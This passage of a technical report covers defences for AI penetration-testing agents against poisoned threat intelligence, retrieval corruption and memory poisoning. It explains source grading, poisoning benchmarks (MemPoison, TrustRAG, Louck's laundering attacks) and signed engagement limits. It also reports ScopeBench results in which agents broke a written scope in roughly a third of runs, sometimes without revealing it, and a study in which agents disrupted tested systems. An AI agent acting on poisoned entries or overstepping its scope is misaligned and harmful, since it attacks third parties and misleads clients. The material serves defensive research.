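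Under the standard, an analyst can give a report grade 1 only if they are certain that the new information comes from a different source than the existing information. Otherwise, the report can get a 2 at most, and only if earlier reports make it likely enough. An agent that followed this rule wouldn't have counted three copies of one report about host B as three confirmations.

An analyst grades a source F when they cannot judge its reliability, and a claim 6 when they cannot judge its truth. Most of the strangers who put exploit code on GitHub are F sources, because the analyst has never used them before. A new claim from one of them may well be an F6, which gives no reason to believe or disbelieve it.

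Grades 4 and 5 are for information that conflicts with earlier reports. That seems risky where attackers can publish reports, because if a false report arrives first, later true ones will be judged against it.

The letter grades also depend on who assigns them. In a discussion among the developers of STIX, Dean (2016) pointed out that one person may think a source is very good while another doesn't, and that reshared data may lack the details needed to grade it. A testing firm would therefore have to keep its own grades, based on how often each source has been right in its own engagements.

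### What happens to the grades in STIX

STIX has an optional confidence field in which the creator rates their own confidence in the data from 0 to 100, so an attacker can enter 100. Other organisations can use a separate Opinion object to record how far they agree with the data.

CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) explains how the agency forms such opinions. It covers indicators, which are patterns such as the address of a malicious server. After checking a list of known harmless items, CISA uses the first of these rules that applies to an indicator reported as malicious:

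| What the organisation knows | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It has observed the indicator itself | Confirmed | 90 |
| One of its analysts has verified it | Probably true | 70 |
| Another source confirms it | Possibly true | 50 |
| None of these | Doubtfully true | 30 |

The low score for another source's agreement makes sense, since that source may have copied the report. The score of 90 for one's own observations would be harder to justify for an agent. CISA's observations include detections by sensors that protect its networks, while an agent's often come from the same machine that can't be assumed trustworthy.

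Converting Admiralty grades to STIX loses information. According to the security company dogesec, STIX has no simple, standard way to represent the full code, and the STIX2 software library for Python converts only the number, so A2 and E2 both become 70. STIX's developers discussed this problem in 2016. Dave Cridland objected that the Admiralty code couldn't become a single confidence score, and Keirstead (2016), of IBM, replied that STIX would need other measures too but that the group should tackle one at a time.

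Under STANAG 2511, a new report may get a 6, which the software library converts to no score. CISA's method would give the same report 30, because no other source has said anything about the subject. But in the library's table, 30 means "doubtful", the grade for information that conflicts with what is already known. An agent that used this table could mistake an unconfirmed report for one that other evidence contradicts.

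Scores can also rise when software converts them, even if there is no new evidence for the claim. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties* describes how its threat-intelligence platform sorts incoming scores into bands and exports one fixed value for each band. A score of 30 is imported as "medium" and exported as 50, which is CISA's score for a claim that another source confirms. A score of 70 is exported as 85, within CISA's range for "confirmed". An agent that relies on these scores should find out who assigned them and whether any software has converted them since.

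### Tracing copies to one origin

STIX has rules that help an agent recognise copies. An organisation that passes on an object unchanged must keep the original identifier and creator. If it changes the object, it becomes the creator and must assign a new identifier, and it should add a "derived-from" link to the original. An agent can merge objects with the same identifier and follow the links back to a common origin.

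The link is only recommended, so a rewritten report may lack one and look like independent evidence. Basic items such as IP addresses have no creator field, so OASIS warns that filtering by author may not keep out invalid ones. OASIS's *STIX Best Practices Guide Version 1.0.0* (2022) recommends that publishers who want to stay anonymous create an anonymous identity instead of leaving the field empty. If they do, the agent can group each publisher's reports without knowing who the publisher is.

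Most blog posts and code repositories aren't in STIX, so the agent has to follow their references itself. Doing so would have left one piece of evidence instead of three for the GCVE record from December 2025. Identical code or the same unusual mistake can also reveal a copy that cites no source. If the agent still can't tell whether the reports are independent, it should treat them as copies, for the same reason an analyst would withhold grade 1.

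### Discounting the report about host B

In the earlier ranking example, host A scored 2.0, and a false report with a likelihood ratio of 9 lifted host B from 0 to 4.0. Suppose the 9 comes from an honest source that would publish such a report with probability 0.9 if B is vulnerable and 0.1 if it isn't. Now add a 0.5 chance that someone controls the source and would publish the claim regardless. The probability of seeing the report becomes:

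If B is vulnerable: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

If B is not vulnerable: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.55 ≈ 1.73 instead of 9. B's initial odds were 1 to 9, so the rest of the calculation is:

New odds = (1/9) × 1.73 ≈ 0.19

p = 0.19 / (1 + 0.19) ≈ 0.16

Score = 0.16 × 10 − 1 ≈ 0.6

A stays first. B has still moved up slightly, and the agent may get to it after A if there is time.

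The 0.5 is an assumption, and the Admiralty grades don't provide a better figure because STANAG 2511 doesn't assign probabilities to its letters. But the agent doesn't need a precise figure, because with these numbers A stays ahead whenever the chance that someone controls the source is above about 15%.

The report is also evidence about its source. An honest source would publish it only 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), while a controlled source always would. The agent should therefore raise its estimate that the source is controlled from 0.5 to about 0.85. The calculation above already includes this update, so the agent shouldn't discount the report again.

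Counting copies as separate evidence is unsafe even with discounting. If the agent treats the report and two copies as independent, each with a 0.5 chance of attacker control, it multiplies B's odds of success by 1.73 three times. B's chance of success then rises to about 0.36 and its score to about 2.6, which puts it ahead of A again.

The same method limits the effect of a false report that A is safe. Taken at full strength, that report cut A's chance of success from 0.30 to about 0.05. With the same rates reversed and the same 0.5 chance of control, A's chance falls only to about 0.20. A's score is then about 1.0, still above B's original 0.

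### A procedure for new claims

The following procedure combines these checks.

1. Record the origin. The agent saves the publisher, the date, the identifier, any references, the original confidence score and whether a signature was valid. (Keeping this record safe once it is in memory is a matter for integrity checks.)
2. Group copies. Reports with a common origin, or without a demonstrably separate one, count as one report.
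3. Look for an independent observation within the scope. The agent could read the installed version through a test account, consult the client's software inventory, or run a harmless check for the feature on which the claim depends.
4. Raise, lower or suspend the claim. A suspended claim stays on file but doesn't affect the ranking.

For host B, suppose the agent finds a separate check that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not B is vulnerable. Starting from the discounted 0.16, the possible outcomes are:

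| Outcome of the check | B's chance of success | B's score | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.63 | 5.3 | Raises the claim and tries B before A |
| Contradicts the claim | 0.02 | −0.8 | Lowers the claim and tries A |
| No check is possible | 0.10 | 0 | Suspends the claim and tries A |

If no check is possible, the agent could also leave B at 0.16, which is reasonable when it has some basis for estimating the chance of control. Suspension is better suited to an F6 report, where any number would be a guess.

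Suspending a claim may also be the right response when its publisher withdraws it. The OASIS guide recommends deleting every version of an object that its creator has revoked, but a penetration-testing agent that did so could discard a correct lead, as with the "rejected" CVE entry that turned out to describe a real flaw.

### Why asking the same system twice may not help

An observation isn't independent if the system that gives it may be lying. Suppose the only available check is a request to host B itself, and there is a 0.5 chance that B is a decoy that always looks vulnerable. One positive reply then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.73, by the same calculation as before. For two positive replies, the ratio is:

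(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1²) = 0.905 / 0.505 ≈ 1.79

The second reply adds almost nothing, but an agent that treated the replies as independent would multiply 1.73 by itself and get 2.98. A third reply brings the ratio back down to 1.73, because three replies from a genuine check that is right nine times out of ten would be inconsistent 27% of the time.

Even this small gain assumes that a genuine check makes mistakes at random. If it goes wrong for a fixed reason, such as an outdated list of versions, it will give the same wrong answer every time, and the second reply will add nothing.

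Repeating a request is more useful when the answers differ, because the difference shows that something is wrong. Repeating the request worked in ATOBench's basket test but not in its SQL-injection test, where every qualifying reply was false. An agent would usually do better to use a different source for its second check, such as the client's inventory.

### Comparing retrieved documents

An agent that searches a library gets several documents at once, so software can compare them before the model relies on any. *GuardRAG* (2026) argues that checking every document in advance is impractical because document collections are often very large or constantly changing.

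*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduces RobustRAG, which divides documents into separate groups, has the model answer the question once from each group, and combines the answers. If ten documents form ten groups and one document is false, it can affect only one of the ten answers. This limit makes a mathematical guarantee possible. Free-text answers are hard to combine, however, because the model may call the same mountain "Mount Everest" in one answer and "Sagarmatha" in another.

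The guarantee depends on false documents being a small minority of the search results. This is a reasonable assumption for a well-known flaw with dozens of genuine write-ups, but for a newly disclosed one, most of the results may be copies of a single false report.

Isolation could also reject correct information. The first working React2Shell exploit appeared among many faulty ones, and a method that favours agreement between documents might have discarded it.

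*PRA-RAG* (2026) also claims provable robustness. It samples sets of three from the retrieved documents and combines numerical representations of their content. Its default test retrieves eight documents and makes 20% of them false, rounded down to one. Of the 56 possible sets of three, 21 contain that document, so most are clean. With two false documents, 36 of the 56 would contain at least one. How much contamination the method can withstand depends on how it combines the sets, but one false document in eight is a mild test, because the attackers an agent needs protection from may well publish several.

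*TrustRAG* (2025) tests a two-stage defence at much higher levels of poisoning. The defence first groups similar documents and removes suspicious ones, then has the model compare the rest with its own knowledge. The table shows results for the full defence on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that draw on more than one document.

| Model | Poisoning rate | Correct answers | Attack succeeded |
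|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 82% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 84% | 1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 100% | 75% | 4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 40% | 78% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 67% | 4% |

The first stage was much weaker alone. In one condition, apparently the 20% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 54% of the time with one model and 47% with another. A likely reason is that there may be only one false document at that rate, with no similar ones to form a suspicious group. This matters for penetration-testing agents because Park and colleagues redirected their agent with only one false article.

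The second stage therefore seems to account for much of TrustRAG's accuracy, and it relies on what the model already knows. If a 100% poisoning rate means that every retrieved document was false, the correct answers can't have come from the documents. HotpotQA suits this approach because its questions are about established facts. A model has no such knowledge of a vulnerability disclosed after its training, and Park and colleagues' false articles about such vulnerabilities usually fooled Claude Opus 4.6. TrustRAG will probably perform worse on new vulnerabilities than it did on general knowledge.

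*GuardRAG* instead relies on the observation that coordinated false documents tend to resemble each other more closely than honest ones do. It retrieves extra documents, removes near-duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and discards suspicious groups. But honest reports about a new flaw can also be very similar, since many paraphrase the same vendor advisory. The defence might then discard the advisory along with its paraphrases and keep a single false article that resembles nothing else.

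Rahul Dev T Y and Nath list TrustRAG, certifiably robust retrieval and methods for tracing poisoned knowledge to its source among the defences for penetration-testing agents. They argue that developers built most existing safeguards for chatbots and other general applications. The tests of TrustRAG and PRA-RAG support that criticism because they measure whether a model answers questions correctly, not whether an agent attacks the right machine.

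### The cost of waiting for confirmation

New intelligence often has only one source. When exploit code appears on GitHub before the CVE entry, an agent that requires a second source may have nothing to compare it with. A filter can unintentionally impose the same requirement. CISA says recipients can discard items below a chosen score, and a threshold of 50 would remove every new indicator that scores 30 because it is unconfirmed.

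Waiting for an official list is slower still. CISA added React2Shell to its list of exploited vulnerabilities about 17 hours after a working exploit became public, which was quick for an official body but too late for a two-hour test that afternoon. The list also covers fewer than one in 200 of the flaws in the CVE catalogue, and a client will want to know about many of the others.

The discount can also lead the agent to choose the worse host. Starting with A loses the agent 2 points if the source of the report about host B was honest, because B's true score was then 4.0, and gains it 2 points if someone controlled the source, because B's score was then 0. The discount helps on average in this example only because, once the report has appeared, the source is more likely than not to be controlled. An agent that applied the same discount to a source with a long record of accurate reports would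 mostly delay valid findings.

A testing firm could reduce the delay by making the required evidence depend on the action. One unconfirmed report might be enough for a harmless version check on an in-scope machine, which takes seconds and may confirm or refute the report. Running a stranger's exploit code should require more evidence, and so should dropping a host from the test because of a report that it is safe, since nobody is likely to notice if that report is wrong. If claims are still unconfirmed when the engagement ends, the agent can list them in the client's report for a person to check.

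## Integrity checks on memory and context

Stored entries need their own checks, because validating outside reports doesn't protect the notes an agent writes about them or the many notes it bases on its own scans. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested 12 such defences on ten language models and found that filters applied when an entry is written miss many entries that become harmful only when combined with others or when a later condition is met.

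The benchmark has 1,227 cases. In each, false content enters memory through a user's message, a tool's output or another agent, and a later task tests whether it changes the model's answer. In 353 cases, a single entry is openly harmful. In another 253, several plausible entries do harm only when the model reads them together. For a penetration-testing agent, one entry might say that the client has a second data centre, another that the centre has moved, and a third might give another company's address as the new location. In the remaining 621 cases, an entry has no effect until a particular task comes up. For example, a false note about how to write the client's report would have no effect until the end of the engagement.

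The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Defence | All cases | One harmful entry | Several entries combined | Entry with a later trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before writing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge before writing | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Ranking by source at retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
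| Consistency check, novelty filter and source ranking | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped about nine in ten of the simplest attacks but only a little over half of the combined attacks. Ranking entries by source worked better against combined attacks than against the others, probably because a search returned only three entries and a combined attack failed if any of its parts was not returned.

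No published test of the defences in this section appears to have used a penetration-testing agent. MemPoison's closest cases involve coding and terminal work, and most of the other tests used assistants that handle things like email, payments or medical records.

An entry can meet a check at four points.

| Point | Input | Test | Result | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | The proposed entry, its source and the existing memory | Does it conflict with trusted entries or look like an attack? | Save, reject or hold for review | False entries that look ordinary |
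| In storage | The stored entries and their recorded hashes | Has anyone changed them? | Accept or raise an alarm | Entries that were false when written |
| At retrieval | The search results and the current request | Are they in date, from the right client and consistent with each other? | Use or drop | False entries that agree |
| Before action | The proposed action and the origin of the information behind it | Does it rest only on untrusted information? | Allow, refuse or ask a person | A wrong decision to do nothing |

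### Filters before writing

MemPoison's consistency check compares a proposed entry with each trusted entry already in memory:

Risk = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u

Here *a* measures how much the wording overlaps, *s* shows whether the two conflict on a specific detail such as an address, and *u* shows whether the new entry uses words like "replace" or "switch". Each lies between 0 and 1, and the filter rejects the entry if the risk exceeds 0.58.

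If the false note "Host D: tested last week" conflicts with no specific detail in memory and contains no update words, its risk can't exceed 0.45, so the filter will always save it. The filter can also reject a true note. If the client moves a server and the agent writes a note replacing the old address, the risk is 0.775 with *a* = 0.5, *s* = 1 and *u* = 1, so the filter rejects the note.

Gao and colleagues' results are weak evidence about such false alarms. With the consistency check, accuracy on tasks with clean memory fell only from 94.4% to 93.7%, but the check admits the benchmark's clean background entries without examining them, and the clean runs contained no other updates that it could wrongly reject. For filters with adjustable thresholds, they aimed to keep 85% of clean entries, accepting the loss of about 15%. A penetration-testing agent that lost that share of its true findings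 could easily miss something important.

As a control, Gao and colleagues rejected every update. This kept all the false entries out, but the models completed only 2.2% of tasks that depended on a legitimate update. They still gave the attacker's answer in 3.7% of cases, so a small part of the corruption measured in the main tests may be chance or scoring error.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* describes a stricter filter, AM-Sentry, for email and calendar assistants. In its strictest setting, a language model scores each proposed memory entry on a seven-point checklist covering the entry's source, any instructions it contains and any conflict with other memories. A second model then looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first model.

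Without a defence, the assistants saved about 98% of the false entries and acted on the false memory about 60% of the time. AM-Sentry's strictest setting reduced the share saved to an average of 15% with three of the four models tested, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, still saved 77%. AM-Sentry can also screen entries when the assistant retrieves them. With both checks, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three stronger models, and 20% of the time with Llama.

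The defence reduced usefulness only slightly. With most models, the score for how closely answers matched a reference fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1 on the A-Mem memory system. It fell further with Llama because that model blocked many legitimate entries. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and the researchers chose its scoring weights by intuition.

AM-Sentry would need changes before it could protect a penetration-testing agent. Its checklist gives the lowest safety score to an entry that could change the agent's behaviour, and a low enough score means automatic rejection. But a penetration-testing agent saves findings so that they will change what it does next.

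Ordinary prompt-injection detectors are a poor substitute for integrity checks. In the same study, DataFilter, a model trained to detect prompt injection, caught none of the attack messages. When asked to look for injections, ChatGPT caught 85% of the messages written as commands but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests.

OWASP's Agent Memory Guard relies partly on fixed patterns. In the project's own tests, reported in Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5%) and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. Two of the three missed attacks contained access tokens slightly longer than its pattern allowed. With only 15 harmless samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 18%. Independent results for the tool are hard to find.

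A filter can also hold a doubtful entry. *MemSentry* (2026) describes a system that can accept an entry, send it for review or quarantine it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping untrusted candidates apart from trusted memory and promoting them only as short, structured entries. The researchers acknowledge that such entries can express less than free-form notes. For instance, a tester's explanation of why an attack almost worked might not fit the structure.

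### Labels that survive summarising

When the agent in the earlier example shortened its note about host D's status page to "Host D: tested last week", it lost the source. A provenance label prevents this if the memory software writes it and the model can't change it. The software labels each piece of information by the channel it arrived through. A summary then inherits the label of its least trusted source, even if everything else in it came from the client.

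*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested labels of this kind. It uses "laundering" for anything that hides an untrusted origin, such as a summary, a trusted tool that repeats an attacker's text, or several planted entries that seem to confirm each other. The table shows how often eight models carried out the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
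|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing which entries each one came from | 0% | 47% |
| Louck's origin labels | 0% | 0% |

The tracing method failed when summarising broke the link between an entry and its source. With the origin labels, the attacks failed in all 192 runs of each type, and the agents could still carry out every legitimate action that had independent support. If an action rested only on an untrusted source, the user had to confirm it. In Mem0, which rewrites entries as it stores them, the labels reduced the attack success rate from 50% to 0%, and the agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions with or without the defence.

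In a separate test, Louck varied the threshold of a language model that judged entries by their content. Blocking every laundered attack also meant blocking every legitimate action. At the lowest threshold that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

Louck designed both the defence and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful. The guarantee assumes that the software always knows the true channel. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes a similar weakness in its defence for groups of agents, which forged provenance data may evade.

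Channels are harder to label in a penetration test. The testing firm may trust its scanner, but the scanner's output repeats whatever the target sends, so the software must label it as coming from the target. Most of the agent's memory would then be labeled untrusted, and asking a person to confirm every action based on it would remove much of the benefit of automation. Recording which host supplied each claim would help, because a second host or the client's inventory could then support it.

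### A three-entry hash chain

A hash is a short value computed from a piece of text, and a change to the text almost always changes the hash. In a hash chain, each new hash also depends on the previous one. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the idea. Suppose the text of each entry corresponds to a number *v*, and the hash is the remainder after dividing by 97:

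h_i = (7 × h_{i−1} + v_i) mod 97, starting from h_0 = 0

| Entry | v | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Host A: login page vulnerable | 14 | 7 × 0 + 14 = 14 | 14 |
| 2. Host D: tested last week | 52 | 7 × 14 + 52 = 150 | 53 |
| 3. Host B: web server found | 33 | 7 × 53 + 33 = 404 | 16 |

Later, an intruder changes entry 1 to "Host A: no flaws found", for which *v* is 20. When the software recalculates the chain, it gets 20, 95 and 19, which don't match the recorded 14, 53 and 16.

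An intruder who can edit the entries might also recompute and replace the recorded hashes, so the testing firm should keep a copy of the latest hash, 16, where the intruder can't reach it. With this copy, the firm can also detect when an intruder restores an older version of the memory, as in the attack that *ElephantAgent* considers. If only the first two entries remain, the chain ends in 53 instead of 16.

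Entry 2 was false when the agent wrote it, but it passes the check because its hash is still 53 every time the software recalculates it. A hash chain can show that nobody has changed the entry, but not whether anyone tested host D.

Hash chains suit an append-only log, in which the agent corrects a mistake by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place. When Louck removed the hash-chained log from the origin-label system, neither the attack rate nor the agent's usefulness changed. The log is mainly useful for working out afterwards what happened.

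### A separate memory for each client

The safest way to stop notes about one client from affecting another's test is to give each client a separate memory store. The software around the agent opens the right store at the start of the engagement, and the model can't search the others. A note that one client's 10.0.0.5 is a printer then can't lead the agent to ignore another client's database at the same address.

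Filtering a shared store of notes by client label is less reliable than keeping a separate store for each engagement, because one missing or incorrect label can expose a note to the wrong engagement. In the Claude Code case, content planted in one project reached a memory that the assistant used in every project.

Keeping a separate memory store for each client doesn't remove false entries about the current client. It also stops the agent from carrying over useful lessons, such as a better way to test a common web server. The testing firm could keep these lessons in a shared collection and have a person check each one and remove client details before adding it. A false lesson about a technique could still get through if it looked reasonable to the reviewer.

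### Expiry dates and comparison at retrieval

An expiry date limits how long a false memory entry can do harm. When the agent retrieves an entry older than the limit for that type of information, the software either drops it or has the agent check it again. A note about permission should expire when the engagement ends, while a recorded software version might need checking after a few days.

In the earlier illustrative calculation, the chance that a false entry affected at least one of five later sessions was 0.9 × (1 − 0.70⁵) ≈ 0.75. If the entry expires after two sessions, the chance falls to:

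0.9 × (1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.46

The agent could undo this protection by copying the entry into a new summary. If the software gives the summary today's date, the false information can outlast the entry's original expiry date. A summary should therefore inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources.

Expiry also removes true entries, some of which the agent still needs. Gao and colleagues leave the effect of ageing memories to future work. Louck's results suggest that false entries don't become harmless on their own, since attacks on the undefended agent still succeeded 51–61% of the time with up to eight sessions between the false entry and its use.

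*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the entries that a memory search returns. The model reasons separately about how each entry would affect its handling of the current request, and the software removes entries that lead to reasoning too different from the rest. The software stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" and has the agent revise later plans that resemble it.

Suppose an agent retrieves five entries about host D. Four describe unfinished checks, which support scanning D, while the fifth, "Host D: tested last week", supports skipping it. The software removes the fifth entry because it conflicts with the other four.

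Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95%, and by more than 97% with a medical-records agent. It cut success by more than 60% for indirect attacks, in which the agent itself saved the false content during an ordinary interaction. These attacks are the closest match to a penetration test. If the 60% is a proportional reduction, an attack that used to succeed half the time would still succeed about one time in five. A-MemGuard also had the highest accuracy on harmless tasks among the defences compared, but this accuracy doesn't measure its rate of false alarms.

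A-MemGuard relies on most stored entries being sound. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, states that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker adds enough consistent false entries to form a majority. An agent could create a similar majority by accident if it keeps copying its own false conclusion into new entries. Grouping entries by origin before comparing them would reduce the problem.

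Comparison is also impossible when a memory search returns only one entry, as it may for a host the agent has just discovered. *MemForm* (2026) tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check in this case without treating the entry as safe. *When Agents Remember Too Much* argues that the method doesn't suit memories made up of separate facts, because they offer no comparable lines of reasoning. This could be a serious limitation for an agent whose notes are mostly software versions, ports and passwords.

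Comparing entries every time the agent searches its memory also takes more work than checking each entry once, when it is written. *MEMSAD* (2026), which proposes a filter of the second kind, reports that its check takes about 2 milliseconds per entry, while A-MemGuard must repeat its work for every request and does more of it as more entries are retrieved.

*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks the entries' metadata for signs of coordinated attacks, such as many entries written in a short burst or by the same writer. A penetration-testing agent would probably trigger false alarms, since an ordinary scan can produce dozens of entries about one host within a minute.

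### Before the agent acts

Louck's system makes its final check when the agent proposes an action with real consequences, such as a payment. If an untrusted entry supplied the payee or another important detail, the system allows the action only when two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that exact action. Changing the payee afterwards cancels the approval. The check needs no extra call to a language model and takes about 1.3 microseconds.

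The equivalent for a penetration test would be to check where the target's address came from and why the agent is attacking it. This could prevent a planted note from causing the agent to attack another company's server. It wouldn't stop the agent from skipping host D, because skipping a host involves no action to check. Louck's system also doesn't block false answers, so a false finding could still reach the client's report. To cover these cases, the software would have to apply the same check when the agent marks a host as finished or a finding as confirmed.

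Before a risky action, the software can also discard the current context and start a new one from trusted settings (the developer's instructions and the testing firm's own copy of the engagement parameters). It then adds only the evidence needed for the decision, such as the original scan result for host B, with its provenance label. An instruction planted earlier in the session disappears unless it is part of that evidence.

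Anthropic's removal of user memories from Claude Code's system prompt was a more limited change of this kind. Rebuilding makes a penetration-testing agent lose its earlier reasoning, so it may repeat work. Rebuilding also can't correct a false scan result, and it depends on the engagement settings being genuine, which signing them is meant to ensure.

### Recovering from a bad entry

Someone first has to find the false entry. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* explains that this is difficult because the attack looks like a normal write in one session and a normal read in another, and neither session contains evidence of both. The testing firm therefore needs logs that cover every session for as long as the memory exists.

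The testing firm can check a suspect memory entry by rerunning the agent's decision without it. Gao and colleagues did this in cases where the model had retrieved the false content. Removing one harmful entry reduced the rate of corrupted answers from 37.4% to 1.1%. For combined entries, the rate fell from 86.2% to 1.8%, but only after the researchers removed the whole set. When they also deleted the false content from storage and repeated the search, more than 90% of the corrupted answers became correct. The researchers knew in advance which entries were false, but a testing firm wouldn't.

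Next, the firm has to trace what the agent derived from the entry. Suppose the agent saved "Host D: tested last week" in session 1, wrote "A, B and D complete" in a session 2 summary, and wrote a report in session 3 that listed all three hosts as tested. Deleting only the original entry would leave the error in the summary and the report. Provenance labels that link each summary to its sources would let the firm find both.

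The firm can then restore a copy of the memory from before session 1. Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*, a comparison by the maker of a competing product, lists snapshots and rollback among Agent Memory Guard's features. Restoring an old copy also removes true entries written since, such as the results for A and B. The firm can add those back from the log if they don't depend on the false entry.

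Restoring memory alone may not be enough. According to OWASP's account of the Claude Code case, the planted content also reached the configuration of hooks, scripts that can affect every interaction. If only the memory had been cleaned, the hooks could still have made the assistant behave as the attacker wanted.

Finally, the firm has to recheck the findings that relied on the false entry and test any hosts that the agent skipped because of it. In this example, it should test host D and correct the client's report. If the engagement has already ended, it needs new permission from the client to test D. If the agent had also turned the entry into a general lesson in a shared collection, the firm would have to look for its effects in reports to other clients.

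## Engagement limits that the agent cannot change

Validation and integrity checks both let some false information through, so a testing firm also needs limits that hold when the agent relies on false information. If the scope is only a paragraph in the prompt, the agent has to remember it and apply it correctly to every machine it finds. One planted note that another company's server belongs to the client could make the agent attack that server.

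If a separate component enforces the scope, the agent's mistake about the server matters much less. The agent can reach the network only through a gateway, which checks each connection against a list of permitted targets that the agent can't edit. The agent still needs a copy of the scope to plan its work, but changing that copy doesn't affect the gateway.

### How well agents follow a written scope

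*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, September 2026) measures how often agents respect a scope that nothing enforces. It has 30 web-security tasks in which the agent has to retrieve a flag. Every flag is outside the scope, so an agent can complete a task only by violating the scope.

In one task, the agent has an ordinary analyst's account at a helpdesk and looks for a code in a ticket that the analyst can't open. The agent can read the ticket only by using an internal function to reassign it to the analyst, but the scope forbids changing a ticket's owner. The agent may try to open the ticket normally, but it has to stop when that fails.

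Eight models attempted each task three times with no restrictions, three times with a scope written as a casual message, and three times with the scope set out formally. That made 2,160 runs, of which 1,440 had a scope. Each run was limited to 100 tool calls and one hour.

In 227 runs, an agent with a scope submitted the flag, which proves that it had broken the scope. An AI judge then reviewed the records of all the other scoped runs and found violations in 331 more. The total of 558 is about 39% of the scoped runs.

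| Model | Tasks completed with no scope | Violations proved by the flag, out of 180 | Further violations found by the judge | Scope adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 17 | 37 | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 58 | 60 | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 42 | 61 | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 34 | 47 | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 24 | 39 | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 36 | 35 | 60.6% |
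| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 8 | 16 | 86.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 8 | 36 | 75.6% |

Trinity had the highest adherence, at 86.7%, but it completed few tasks even without restrictions, so it may often have failed to reach the boundary. Opus 4.8 was the most capable model, yet it kept to the scope twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. It still broke the scope in 30% of its runs.

In 46 of the judge's 331 cases, the flag appeared in a tool's output but the agent never handed it in. The researchers often saw a model get the flag, recognise that it had gone out of scope, and look for a permitted route until it ran out of turns. A client who saw only the final result would think these agents had stayed within the limits. In the other 285 cases, the agent tried something forbidden without getting the flag. An attempt counted even if the server rejected it.

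The judge was too strict. A security expert reviewed 100 runs in which the agent hadn't handed in a flag, 50 of which the judge had marked as violations. The expert agreed with 36 of those 50 and found no violations in the other 50. If the same error rate applies to all 331 cases the judge marked, about 238 were real violations, and the overall violation rate falls from 39% to about 32%. The models' adherence then ranges from 38.1% to 95.6%.

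Formal wording made no consistent difference. Averaged over all the models, the violation rate was 0.4 percentage points lower with the casual message, well within the range of chance. Opus 4.8 violated the scope 11.1 points more often with the casual message, while Qwen violated it 7.8 points more often with the formal one. With only 30 tasks, these differences could also be due to chance. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that a firm should state the scope clearly but shouldn't rely on the wording to contain the agent.

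These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, where an agent can usually make progress without leaving the scope. But there was no attacker, and every agent had a true statement of its scope and had to choose between obeying it and finishing the task. If a poisoned note had told the agent that the forbidden system was in scope, the agent might have seen no conflict. ScopeBench doesn't measure how much such a note would reduce adherence.

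The tasks also look like practice exercises. A model that recognises this might be more careful than usual, or might treat the rules as less important because nobody can get hurt.

### The fields of an engagement file

The client and the testing firm can put the engagement parameters in a file and sign it before the test starts. The table shows an example file for a one-week test.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
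|---|---|---|
| Targets | The client's web shop at 203.0.113.10 and its stock server at 203.0.113.11 | The gateway refuses anything not listed |
| Exclusions | The shop's live payment page | Protects part of a permitted system |
| Techniques | Web tests with two test accounts; no changes to customer data | Limits what the agent may do to a target |
| Time window | 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., 12–16 October | Keeps tests away from busy hours |
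| Rate | 10 requests per second in total | Prevents the test from overloading the shop |
| Expiry | 6 a.m. on 17 October | Makes the whole file invalid after this time |
| Approval of changes | The client's head of IT and the firm's lead tester, together | Says whose signatures can change the other fields |

As with a signed threat report, a valid signature on the file doesn't prove that its contents are true, so 203.0.113.10 might still not belong to the client. The agent must not have access to the signing keys, because it could then write and sign a new file.

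A list of targets isn't enough, because an agent can badly damage a system it has permission to test. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project, Ho ran four models against a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. Each model had 30 minutes per system, and every service on the named host was in scope. An automatic check ran every 20 seconds to see whether the system still worked. With Claude Haiku, the website passed only 65.5% of these checks and the water plant 17.1%.

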